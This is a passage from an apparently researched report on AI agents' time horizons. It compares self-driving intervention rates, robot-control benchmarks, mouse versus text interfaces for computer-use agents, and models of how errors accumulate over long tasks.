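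## Driving and robot control

A researcher can mark a web task as a success or a failure once the agent submits an order or an answer. Driving has no such end point, because a trip can last five minutes or five hours, so METR based its driving horizons on how long a car travels before somebody has to take over. By that method, Tesla's driver-assistance software had a 50% horizon of about 34 hours in mid-2026, if only safety-critical takeovers count as failures. That is nearly a working week, but a long drive demands much less of an agent than a week-long project. Robots that handle objects have far shorter horizons, probably between a few seconds and a few minutes.

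### From a failure rate to a horizon

The calculation assumes a constant hazard rate, so a car that has driven safely for three hours is as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just set off. If failures come every m hours on average, the probability of driving for t hours without one is

P(no failure) = e^(−t/m)

Setting this equal to a success rate p and solving for t gives the horizon, m × ln(1/p). For a success rate of one half, that is m × ln 2, or about 69% of the mean time between failures. A car that needs one intervention an hour would have these horizons:

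| Success rate | ln(1/p) | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 42 minutes |
| 80% | 0.223 | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 0.010 | 36 seconds |

At a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For METR's software tasks, where researchers fit a logistic curve instead, the 80% horizon is usually between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon. Whether software agents also fail at a constant rate is a separate question.

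A 50% success rate is a poor standard for driving because a failure, such as running a red light, can injure someone, while a coding agent's failure wastes some money and time. A taxi with a 42-minute horizon would need an intervention on about 22% of its 15-minute trips. Electrek reported in early 2025 that Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's self-driving work, wants critical interventions to be as rare as collisions are for human drivers, or about one every 700,000 miles, for driving without supervision. At an average of 40 miles per hour, that is a 50% horizon of about 12,000 hours, or six working years, and a 99% horizon of about 176 hours.

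A constant rate is also a simplification. A busy junction is riskier than an empty motorway, so a car's average rate depends on where people use it.

### Tesla's volunteer data

Tesla sells its software as Full Self-Driving (FSD), although in customers' cars it needs a driver ready to take over. METR used data from a website where volunteers report these takeovers, known as disengagements. It left out software versions with few recorded miles and gave city and highway miles equal weight. It assumed speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, which average 40 miles per hour over equal distances. The resulting horizon doubled about every 20 months.

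Volunteers for the *FSD Community Tracker* log problems on the car's screen during a trip (Fortune, 2025). The tracker counts a disengagement as critical if the driver had to prevent something unsafe, such as an accident or a missed stop sign. Choosing the wrong lane is usually non-critical. In July 2025 the tracker had one critical disengagement about every 340 miles, according to Fortune. At 40 miles per hour, this gives a 50% horizon of 5.9 hours, which was already longer than METR's software horizon of 100 minutes. Counting every disengagement would make the driving horizon much shorter.

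By June 2026 the average had risen to about 1,950 miles for version 14 of the software, according to *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a blog analysis of the tracker's data. That is about five times the 395 miles it gives for the best-documented release of version 13. The analysis estimates a doubling time of just under a year, much shorter than METR's 20 months, but the estimate is based on six data points and gives the most weight to the latest.

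Small samples can make these averages misleading, because failures are so rare that a single one can halve the average. An early release of version 14 seemed to average 9,300 city miles between critical disengagements, based on a small number of drives by early users. The average fell sharply as more people installed the software, and some took this as a sign that it had become worse. Yet 12 of the 17 volunteers with usable data on both versions had the same or a higher rate of trips without a critical disengagement on version 14.

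The data also depend on drivers' choices. METR warned that people may turn FSD on only where they expect it to work. A nervous driver will take over earlier than a relaxed one, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the car would have corrected itself.

### Waymo's driverless service

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The human figure is partly an estimate, because it includes a correction for crashes not reported to the police. The taxis' rate of serious-injury crashes was 95% lower than the human benchmark.

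Tesla has also run taxis without a safety monitor in the car since January 2026. In July, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reported the company's account of its record. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), by a critic of Tesla, gives a less favourable account based on crash reports filed with the US road-safety regulator. It counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July, so Tesla's claim depends on which incidents it considers notable. The total had reached 24 by the end of September, over nearly two million miles.

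The table converts these figures into horizons, assuming 40 miles per hour throughout. Actual city speeds are probably lower, which would lengthen the taxis' horizons.

| System | What counts as a failure | Miles per failure | 50% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD, July 2025 | Critical takeover by the owner | 340 | 5.9 hours | 5 minutes |
| Tesla FSD, June 2026 | Critical takeover by the owner | 1,950 | 34 hours | 29 minutes |
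| Waymo, California tests in 2025 | Takeover by a test driver | 19,234 | 333 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Tesla driverless taxis, to September 2026 | Any reported crash | about 83,000 | 1,400 hours | 21 hours |
| Waymo driverless taxis, to June 2026 | Crash with an injury | 1.5 million | 26,000 hours | 375 hours |

The differences between rows come largely from what counts as a failure. Tesla's horizon is about 40 times longer when a failure means a crash in a driverless taxi rather than an owner taking over the driving, though the taxis also use a modified version of the software. The two companies' crash figures aren't comparable either, because Tesla's 24 crashes include minor ones.

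Waymo's cars went about ten times as far between takeovers in tests as Tesla's did in June 2026, but the two figures were collected under different conditions. Waymo's test drivers are employees working in areas the company has chosen, while Tesla's volunteers drive wherever they like and report only the takeovers they consider critical. The Waymo figure comes from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a tally of state data by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. The California DMV, which collects the data, warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that its disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies. It doesn't require them from services that have moved beyond testing, and it plans to replace them with other measures, including how often driverless cars get stuck.

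A self-driving car can fail to finish a trip even if it doesn't crash, because it may stop in the road and wait for help. Remote workers then assist, usually by giving the car guidance instead of steering it. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, US Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often this happens, and all of them, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to say. Tesla disclosed that its workers can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, and Motorhead found five robotaxi crashes in which a remote worker was driving.

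Waymo's staffing only loosely indicates how much help its cars need. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which together drove over four million miles a week. If each worker handled one-minute requests nonstop, the cars would need help about every six miles. If each worker handled one such request an hour, the cars would need help about every 340 miles. Counting requests for help as failures would give Waymo a 50% horizon of six minutes in the first case and six hours in the second, compared with two working months or more than a decade in the table.

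### Why a long drive is not a long project

Most of a drive can be divided into parts, whereas METR looks for software tasks that are hard to divide. A self-driving car needs information about its destination and the traffic around it, but rarely about a junction it passed an hour ago. A 40-hour drive is therefore closer to thousands of short tasks in a row than to a week-long project.

The driving horizon mainly measures how rarely the car makes a serious mistake. An agent on a long project needs this reliability too, but it must also keep track of the task state, which driving hardly tests. Waymo's results are good evidence that a machine can perceive and act in a complicated physical environment for very long periods. They come from a specialised system, though, and don't show that a general-purpose agent could do the same.

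### How a robot turns images into movement

Tasks for robots that handle objects are more like the ones METR times, because a task such as putting away a cup has an end. The model that controls such a robot is called a policy. It takes the latest camera images, usually with the positions of the robot's joints, and an instruction such as "pick up the red cup". It outputs targets for the next movements, such as where the gripper should be and whether it should close. A faster control program turns each target into motor commands and keeps the arm steady until the next target arrives. The policy then receives new images and adjusts the movement.

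Many recent policies are vision-language-action models. Developers begin with a model trained on images and text, then train it on recordings of robots so that it learns which movements suit which images. These policies can still fail when the scene or the wording of the instruction changes.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) describes a newer approach, in which a general model such as GPT-6 Astra directs the robot. If a user asks for the red cup, the model might divide the job into finding, grasping, carrying and placing it. It can call a separate policy for each step or send movement targets itself. After the grasp, it checks the camera image, because the grasping program may report success while the cup is still on the shelf.

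### Short tasks, usually in simulation

METR's 2025 work used 18 tasks from RLBench, a set of robot-arm tasks. It took the length of the demonstrations supplied with each task as the human time. But a demonstration shows how long a robot arm takes, and a person using their hands may be much faster, so a horizon based on those times could be too long.

More recent tests are also short. Grid Robotics compared the scope of 26 benchmarks, most of which test single tasks at a workbench or in a room. The longest continuous test it lists has 25 household tasks in a row, over three hours in a simulated kitchen. None of the benchmarks covers a workflow of interdependent tasks that share resources and deadlines, or a job lasting several days. The table of published results in Grid Robotics gives success rates but not how often people intervened, so those results can't be converted the way the driving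 data can.

Scores on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, give a rough estimate of the time horizon for robot control. Each task allows between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement. GPT-6 Astra completed 22.5% of the tasks when it controlled the arm directly, and 46.9% in an official evaluation with tools developed on the benchmark's own tasks. A later version of that system reached 85% with about a page of guidance per task. If a typical task takes a person 25 seconds and the slope is METR's usual 0.6, these scores give horizons of about 6 seconds, 22 seconds and 3 minutes. The true human times are unknown, but even the longest of these horizons is hundreds of times shorter than the working week that Faisal reports for the same model in software.

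The estimate may still be generous, because many simulations pause while the model thinks. On RoboDojo, one team estimated an average of 55 minutes of computation per attempt. In another system, swapping two T-shaped blocks took 34.7 minutes, or 12.5 minutes when the model could keep thinking while the robot moved, although each figure comes from a single run. Slowness by itself doesn't shorten a time horizon, but it matters if the surroundings keep changing. On 54 tasks with moving elements, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 when the simulation waited and 17 when it didn't.

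Scores are lower on broader tests. GPT-6 Astra completed 19% of RobotWorld's tasks but none of the 11 that involved moving around on legs or wheels. On HumanCLAW, where a simulated humanoid has to find an object in a house and reach it, the best model found the object in 64.9% of attempts but completed the task in 16.8%. Most failures came from difficulty keeping track of the robot's own body, a perception problem separate from recognising the object.

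### Four conditions that favour software

Grid Robotics attributes much of agents' success in software to four conditions, and argues that agents are less capable in kinds of work where these conditions are weaker. The first is a native interface, meaning that a model can read the state of its work and act on it in text. The second is outcomes that a program can quickly verify. The third is abundant training data, and the fourth is cheap environments that developers can copy and reset.

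Loading a wine glass into a dishwasher satisfies none of these conditions well. A coding agent can read the exact contents of a file, but a robot has to infer the position of a transparent, partly hidden glass from its cameras, and the cameras can't show how heavy or slippery the glass is. People correct their grip by touch within tens of milliseconds, while a general model may need several seconds for one decision. Of these conditions, the lack of a native interface affects perception most directly, though it also makes acting harder.

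Robots have a harder time checking their results than coding agents do. Software tests can fail within seconds and point to the broken line. The robot has to judge from another image whether the glass is stable, and it may not find out until after the wash that the glass was touching a plate. On RoboDojo, hiding the signal that a task had succeeded cut two systems' average scores from 83.2 to 63.5 and from 42.0 to 26.1. The robot's cameras and the tasks were the same, so the drop came from having to decide when the work was finished. Agents often declared success too early, as they did on the desktop.

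Robot data are scarce because someone usually has to operate a robot to produce them. One well-known collection has 76,000 recordings, about 350 hours, and took 50 people a year to gather. By comparison, OpenAI trained an early coding model on 54 million public code repositories. More recordings could improve both the robot's perception of the glass and its handling of it, so the scarcity of data can't be classed solely as a problem of perception or of handling.

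Software environments are easier to reset than physical ones. A developer can restore a damaged code folder and run a thousand copies of the same test, but when a robot practises handling a glass, a person or another robot program has to put the glass back after each attempt. Accurate simulation removes much of this disadvantage. With thousands of simulated copies practising at once, a four-legged robot learned to walk over uneven ground in about 20 minutes. Simulators are less accurate for soft materials, liquids and contact between objects.

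Grid Robotics treats the consequences of errors as a constraint, alongside time and the robot's changing body. A robot can't undo breaking a glass, so it can't safely learn by trying every grip. Its motors also heat up and wear, so the same command may later produce a weaker movement. When researchers changed only the simulated hardware and its setup, including camera positions and motor strength, the success rate of eight policies fell from 93.2% to 50.9% at the most severe setting.

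The four conditions fit the broad ranking of domains, but the ranking doesn't establish which condition matters most. Robots lack all four, so the effect of each can't be separated, and METR's comparison of software with computer use, which Grid Robotics cites, has a similar problem. WebArena agents could read web pages as text and still had short horizons, so a native interface is not enough. It isn't always necessary either. Waymo's cars have to interpret sensor readings and can't undo a collision, yet they have driven hundreds of millions of miles with a much lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers.

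## The same tasks with and without a graphical interface

If poor perception and clumsy handling of the screen keep desktop horizons short, a model should do far better when it can do the same tasks through text. Models from 2024 and 2025 often did better this way, but not by enough to close the gap with software tasks. Several newer models perform about as well with a mouse as with text commands. Nearly all of these experiments used short tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about week-long projects.

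### How large the improvement should be

METR's curve turns the perception explanation into a prediction. Suppose an agent completes a share p₁ of some tasks by mouse and a share p₂ of the same tasks by text. If the tasks are about equally long, the human time cancels out, and the ratio of the two horizons is

h₂/h₁ = 2^((logit p₂ − logit p₁)/β)

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds of success. This is convenient because few of these experiments timed people. With the usual slope of 0.6, closing a fiftyfold gap means multiplying the odds of success by about 30. An agent that completes 40% of desktop tasks by mouse should then complete about 95% of them by text, and one that completes 20% should reach 88%.

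If a model still fails about as often with a text interface that covers the whole task, that counts against the explanation that the graphical interface causes the failures. Failures caused by a poor text interface wouldn't count against it, because the agent would only have exchanged one interface problem for another. A large improvement would support the explanation only if the agent still had to make the same decisions when using text commands.

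### Adding tools to OSWorld

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 158 tools for OSWorld's short desktop tasks. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to outside programs.) For example, an agent could install a code editor extension with one tool call instead of at least four steps on the screen. Agents could choose between a tool call and a mouse or keyboard action at every step. The table gives average scores over three runs with a limit of 50 steps, and the horizon ratio derived from them.

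| Agent | Screen only | Screen and tools | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 2.8 |
| o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 1.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% | 1.2 |
| Agent-S2.5 (o3 plus a grounding model) | 47.1% | 49.5% | 1.1 |

The agents that were already good at using the screen gained little. Claude gained three points, not much more than the two Gemini gained in a separate test when Jia and colleagues changed only the order of the tool descriptions.

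Agent-S2.5 uses o3 to decide what to do and a second model to find where to click. It completed 47.1% of the tasks by mouse, compared with 12.8% for o3 alone, which corresponds to a horizon eight times as long. Agent-S2.5 also organises the work differently, so the second model may not explain the whole difference. But o3 evidently had serious trouble with the interface, and tools added almost nothing once a better system handled the screen.

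Jia and colleagues also report that agents rarely used the tools well, with a "tool invocation rate" of 36.3% at best. This rate counts only tasks that the agent completed in a way reviewers considered appropriate, so it can't exceed the success rate. When Claude succeeded at tasks where a tool would help, it used one about five times in six.

Combining steps remained difficult even with tools. On tasks that required four rounds of tool use, Claude completed 16.7% with tools and none by mouse.

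### Programming by mouse

In *Programming with Pixels*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) ran the reverse experiment, making agents do work through a screen that they do well in text. The agents programmed in an ordinary code editor that they could see only through screenshots. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 22.9% on 300 tasks with a limit of 20 steps. When it could also edit files and run terminal commands directly, it averaged 50.7%. That is roughly a fourfold difference in horizon, though some tasks are not scored simply as success or failure.

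The handicap from using a graphical interface was larger for older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 10.5% with the interface and 45.5% without it, nearly a tenfold difference in task horizon. The handicap therefore more than halved between two models released about seven months apart.

On HumanEval, which asks for short functions, agents scored 25% through the graphical interface and 100% with text commands. They knew how to write the functions but couldn't reliably enter them into the editor. Text commands didn't help on broader work such as changing settings, debugging and reorganising code, where Sonnet 4 scored 40% without them and 38% with them. Claude's score on the code-reorganising tasks rose from 25% to 75% when the instructions told it to use the editor's renaming and moving features. It could operate those features but hadn't chosen to use them, which is a planning failure.

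Aggarwal and Welleck also numbered the buttons and fields so that an agent could pick a number instead of estimating coordinates, but agents still picked the wrong elements. This partly tests whether page structure can replace a screenshot, and the result agrees with agents' short horizons on WebArena's text pages.

### Newer models by mouse and by command

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 343 desktop tasks, both with a mouse and through the command line, where a user types instructions as text. They had left out programs that don't suit the command line, so the selection favoured text. The command-line agent could also write Python and use ready-made commands for each program. It completed 67.2% of the tasks, compared with 73.0% for the mouse agent. By the formula, its task horizon would be about a quarter shorter than the mouse agent's.

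In a stricter comparison, *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the text agents change files only through each program's ready-made commands. GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of 440 tasks through the graphical interface but 24.3% with the commands. However, the commands were a poor substitute because they could satisfy only 37.6% of the checks that decided whether a task was complete.

Zhou and colleagues then had a model repair the commands until they made it possible to pass every check. GPT-5.5's success rate using commands rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. The researchers didn't test GPT-5.5 with a mouse, but the closest comparison, GPT-5.4's 59.1% with a mouse, gives a horizon ratio of 1.7 in favor of commands. Some of that advantage may come from the newer model, and the repairs relied on knowing what the checks would test.

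Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, kept even the available operations the same. Their agents, which ran on Google's Gemini Flash models, did four kinds of task, including finding a way through a simulated building and marking an object in a video. The agents either clicked buttons or called the same operations as text. The scores differed by at most four points, and clicking scored higher on two of the four tasks. The agents had to interpret images whichever method they used, so the experiment is good evidence about interface handling but weak evidence about perception.

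A text interface still helps some agents. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), a model trained to combine the mouse with the command line solved a net 41 more of 244 OSWorld tasks with both than with the mouse alone, a gain of 17 percentage points. Training may matter because an agent has to choose the better method for each situation.

### Websites and phones

*Beyond Browsing* (2024) compared three agents on WebArena. One used the browser, one called the sites' APIs (the commands a site offers to other programs), and a hybrid could do both. The API agent beat the browsing agent on most sites, and the hybrid did best on every site. The hybrid used both methods in 78% of tasks and succeeded in 42% of those. It succeeded in 40% of the tasks where it used only APIs and 25% of those where it only browsed.

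These last figures don't isolate the effect of the interface, because the hybrid agent chose its method for each task and may have browsed mainly where the API was incomplete. But it completed about 39% of the tasks overall, so the 2024 models failed most of the benchmark even with API access.

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found that, on phones, all three command-line agents beat all three screen agents, in about half as many steps. The command-line agents' advantage was greatest on tasks that required filtering or adding up many items, where a short program can replace a lot of scrolling. However, the 45 tasks were chosen to favour the command line, and the command-line agents included Claude Opus 4.7, while the screen agents used much smaller models. Even so, Opus 4.7 completed only 68.9% of the tasks.

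### Clicking accurately and reading the screen

Grounding benchmarks test a single step of computer use. The model receives a screenshot and a description of an element, such as "the new project button", and must locate it. According to *GUI-Actor* (2025), the original ScreenSpot has 1,272 such instructions. Its harder successor, *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025), has 1,581 tasks on high-resolution screens, covering professional software for engineering, video production and similar work.

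*GUI-Spotlight* (October 2025) reported 52.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro for a small model specialised in grounding. A general model of the same size started at 26.8% and gained about 12 points from the same training method. Larger models have probably improved more. Aggarwal and Welleck note in a November paper that agents in 2024 often needed numbered labels or a separate grounding model, whereas a general model can now write click coordinates as ordinary text.

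Task completion rose too, and the best OSWorld score more than doubled between 2025 and August 2026. But models also became better at planning, so the two trends alone can't show how much grounding contributed. The Agent-S2.5 result is more direct evidence that grounding mattered.

An agent can also click accurately but misunderstand the screen. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (2025) found that models could identify what buttons and menus do but had trouble recognising the state of the system and judging whether a task was complete. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) argue in *Desktop-Delta Bench* that tests on single screenshots can't measure whether a model understands how one screen led to the next. A model with a perfect ScreenSpot-Pro score could therefore fail to notice that a file hadn't been saved.

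Zhou and colleagues tested whether agents fail because they don't know the right sequence of clicks. For 176 tasks, they added explicit instructions, including the menu paths, the order of actions and the dialogs to confirm. GPT-5.4's success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, though it finished about a fifth faster. This is surprising because they attributed 61% of the 80 failures they classified on the full benchmark to carrying out the workflow wrongly, for example by skipping a confirmation or stopping early. If most of these errors came from not knowing the workflow, the instructions should have helped more. The result fits better with agents having trouble using the controls or keeping track of what they have already done.

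### Steps and seconds

Agents are slower when they work through a graphical interface, even when they succeed. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 622 seconds per task using the graphical interface and 141 seconds using commands.

Part of the delay comes from unnecessary steps. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) compared 16 agents with action sequences people had worked out for the same tasks, and found that leading agents' sequences were 2.7 to 4.3 times longer than necessary. It also found that calls to the language model were the main source of delay. The software that carries out the actions adds less delay. *cua-speedrun* (2026) measured about 2.5 to 3.5 seconds per action in two common test environments, mostly because of a fixed two-second wait. Sonnet 4.6 took about 21 seconds per step on the full OpenComputer benchmark, so removing such a wait would save about a tenth of the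 time.

These delays shorten the time horizon only if the agent reaches a limit or the screen changes in the meantime. One of Zhou and colleagues' tasks was to draw a four-page diagram of a software system. The screen agents ran out of steps with most of the pages, labels or connecting lines missing, while the command-line agents created them directly and finished. More steps might have let the screen agents finish, but they wouldn't have closed o3's gap on OSWorld, where it completed 20.4% of the tasks with tools in at most 15 steps, compared with 12.8% by mouse in up to 50.

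### When the tool does part of the work

A single text command can do work that would otherwise take an agent several steps. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, gave agents the same tasks in older and newer versions of desktop programs, always through the programs' text interfaces. In the mapping program QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 33% of the tasks with the oldest version and 65% with the newest, counting a task as complete if any of three attempts succeeded. One task was to colour a map of countries by GDP in equal intervals. In the old version, the agent had to construct eleven intervals itself, and it failed after 33 turns. The new version has a command that builds all the intervals from one number, and the agent succeeded in 11 turns.

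Both versions use text, yet the improvement is about as large as the one Sonnet 4 got from text commands in *Programming with Pixels*. Some of the apparent benefit of avoiding the screen may therefore come from having more convenient commands. This concern applies particularly to OSWorld-MCP, because some of its tools came from programs that o3 wrote to solve the benchmark's own tasks. Jia and colleagues packaged the programs that worked and removed tools that fitted only a single task, but the remaining tools may still contain parts of the solutions, which would make the interface look more important than it is.

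Poor commands have the opposite effect. Wu and colleagues found that agents succeeded on only 17.4% of their tasks with CLI-Anything, the collection of commands that both Wei's and Zhou's teams used, but on 68.5% when they used the programs' own text interfaces directly. Wei and colleagues' agent could get around bad commands by writing Python, but Zhou and colleagues' agents could not. With a better text interface, agents might have outperformed those using the mouse in both comparisons.

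A command-line interface can also leave out information that the screen would show. A graphical program fills in default names and settings, whereas a command-line agent may have to supply them and sometimes guesses wrong. Even after the repairs, GPT-5.5 completed 42% of the spreadsheet tasks from the command line, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 using a mouse. On the web tasks, the figures were 35% and 88%.

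### How much of the gap is left

METR measured o3's software horizon at about two hours, so o3's desktop results allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap is due to the interface. If OSWorld's tasks typically take a person two minutes, o3 working alone by mouse had a desktop horizon of about 13 seconds, and Agent-S2.5, with its separate grounding model and the tools, had one of about two minutes. Better interface handling thus made the desktop horizon about nine times longer, which closed about a third of the gap measured in doublings, but the software horizon was still about sixty times longer. The estimate depends on the assumed slope, and a complete text interface might have closed more of the gap, because the tools didn't cover every task.

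For the newer models, the measured penalty for using the graphical interface is even smaller. The ratios run from slightly below one for Sonnet 4.6 to 1.7 for the repaired commands, while desktop and software horizons differ by roughly 32- to 62-fold. On tasks that take people minutes, most of that gap must come from something other than using the graphical interface. GPT-5.5 works mostly through code on OSWorld 2.0 and still fails most of the benchmark's workflows, which suggests the same is true of tasks that take an hour or two, though there is no matched test using a mouse.

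Interface errors could matter more in longer work because there are more chances to make them. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents used 301 to 450 steps on 19% of the tasks that take people under half an hour, and on 43% of those that take over two hours. Suppose one action in a thousand causes an unnoticed mistake that ruins the result. A run of 375 actions would then fail about 31% of the time from such mistakes alone, and a project of 6,000 actions would almost always fail. Text commands would help by reducing the number of actions, and checking the work along the way would also help. Testing whether interface errors matter more in longer work would require giving the same model the same many-hour desktop projects twice, once with a mouse and once with a complete text interface.

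In software, agents already work mainly through text, but their estimated 80% horizons are still shorter than a week, so weak perception can't be the main reason those horizons aren't longer.

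## Losing track of a long task

Accumulated error is one explanation that would apply in every domain. A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake and more task state to keep up to date, even when everything it reads is plain text.

### A small error rate over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake. If every step has to be right, the agent has a 74% chance (0.99^30) of completing a 30-step task, but only a 4% chance of completing a 318-step task.

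Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation round to find how long a task the agent can complete. If p is the success rate per step and s is the required success rate for the whole task, the number of steps is

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
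| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% cuts its errors to a tenth, which allows tasks ten times as long. A test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, so Sinha and colleagues think short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

On the desktop, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the original OSWorld tasks. If they took it about 30 steps each, it got about 99.4% of steps right. At that rate, it would complete about 32% of 190-step workflows. It actually completed 18.5% of the longer workflows in OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action at a time. If these step counts are about right, its error rate per step was higher on the longer workflows.

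That is only suggestive. The step counts are rough, and the same error rate would predict exactly 18.5% at 281 steps. Steps also aren't independent, since an agent that misunderstands the task at the start may take a hundred wrong steps because of that one mistake. A stuck agent also keeps trying, so a high step count can be a result of failure as well as a cause. OSWorld 2.0's stricter scoring also lowers scores.

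### Does the risk change during a task?

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, applies the same idea to METR's data, with human time in place of steps. It assumes a constant hazard rate, as the conversion for driving did. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. If the model is right, long tasks probably consist of many parts that must all succeed, and agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

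People did better on long tasks than they would have if their risk of failing had stayed constant throughout a task. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant risk, they would have succeeded about 6% of the time at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at repairing their mistakes. The result could also come from combining people of different abilities in one curve.

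In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate for agents too. METR's data suggested a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive:

P(success) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the timescale, and k determines whether the hazard falls during a task (k below 1), stays constant (k equal to 1) or rises (k above 1). The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what each curve implies for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

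| Curve | Success on 8-hour tasks | Success on 80-hour tasks | Success on 200-hour tasks | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 87% | 25% | 3% | 35 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 (typical agent) | 77% | 35% | 16% | 2 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 (people) | 68% | 41% | 28% | 2 seconds |
| METR's curve, usual slope (odds of success fall 45% per doubling) | 80% | 35% | 20% | 12 minutes |

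METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, although Ord finds the Weibull more plausible in principle. The two curves nearly match for tasks of 8 to 200 hours, but their 99% horizons differ sixfold, and Ord considers the 99% horizon deeply uncertain.

If the hazard fell during a task, an agent on a week-long project would be less likely to fail on the second day than on the first. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a horizon curve can't establish this, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard seem to fall even when it is constant within every task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent completes 73% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, it would complete 8% of eight-hour tasks, but it completes 36%, nearly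 all of them easy ones.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that whenever METR's curve puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as it usually does, some mixture of constant hazards would produce exactly the same curve, and so would some mixture of hazards that rise during each task.

Agents might succeed less often on longer tasks because those tasks contain a hard problem, rather than because errors accumulate. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess opponent. This model fits METR's data about as well as one with a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failure per unit of task length.

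Zhao's remedy is to run the agent on each task more than once and count how often two runs both succeed. If the hazard is constant within each task, two successful runs at a four-hour task are exactly as likely as one successful run at an eight-hour task (36% in the example above). If the hazard falls as a task goes on, two four-hour runs are riskier than one eight-hour run, because the agent must get through the dangerous early stage twice. If the hazard rises, the two four-hour runs are safer.

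On METR's published runs, none of Zhao's main analyses found clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in the original data, the results suggested a hazard that rises at least part of the time. For this comparison, Zhao used runs from different batches, because a fault shared within a batch could have made its runs succeed or fail together. The newer data are less clear. Three of the five models that allowed this comparison showed the same pattern, but none of the ten models did in a separate analysis of only the tasks that METR had timed people on.

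Even the stronger result has two possible explanations: agents may become more likely to fail as they work, or longer tasks may be harder per minute from the start. Zhao suggests separating these explanations by testing agents on the same task at several lengths and deliberately inserting errors. Researchers have done something similar with very simple tasks.

### Long tasks made of easy steps

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, outside knowledge or ability to read a screen. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of the seven open models in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

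The models also became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Very large models stayed almost perfectly accurate for 100 turns if their history was correct, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. These larger models therefore got worse mainly because they failed to recover from earlier errors. Smaller models also got worse as the text grew longer, which is closer to forgetting.

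Those models answered immediately. When Qwen3 models could reason first, errors in the history no longer affected them. Reasoning also allowed much longer calculations within a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If its error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Agents with reasoning models therefore won't necessarily lose track of long routine work, though this test didn't include choosing what to do next.

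*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separates forgetting from other mistakes. A small model without reasoning processed 400 records one at a time. It had to number each record, add two integers and recognise any code it had seen before. In 20 runs it never lost count, but it did forget older codes. In the second half, it missed 28 of 160 codes repeated from 150 or 300 steps earlier, compared with 4 of 100 repeated from 5 or 40 steps earlier. It also claimed to recognise new codes once before step 200 and 39 times afterwards.

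Serval then secretly added 10 to the count in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model carried the wrong number forward and never corrected it. It had added one to its last answer without checking that answer against the records.

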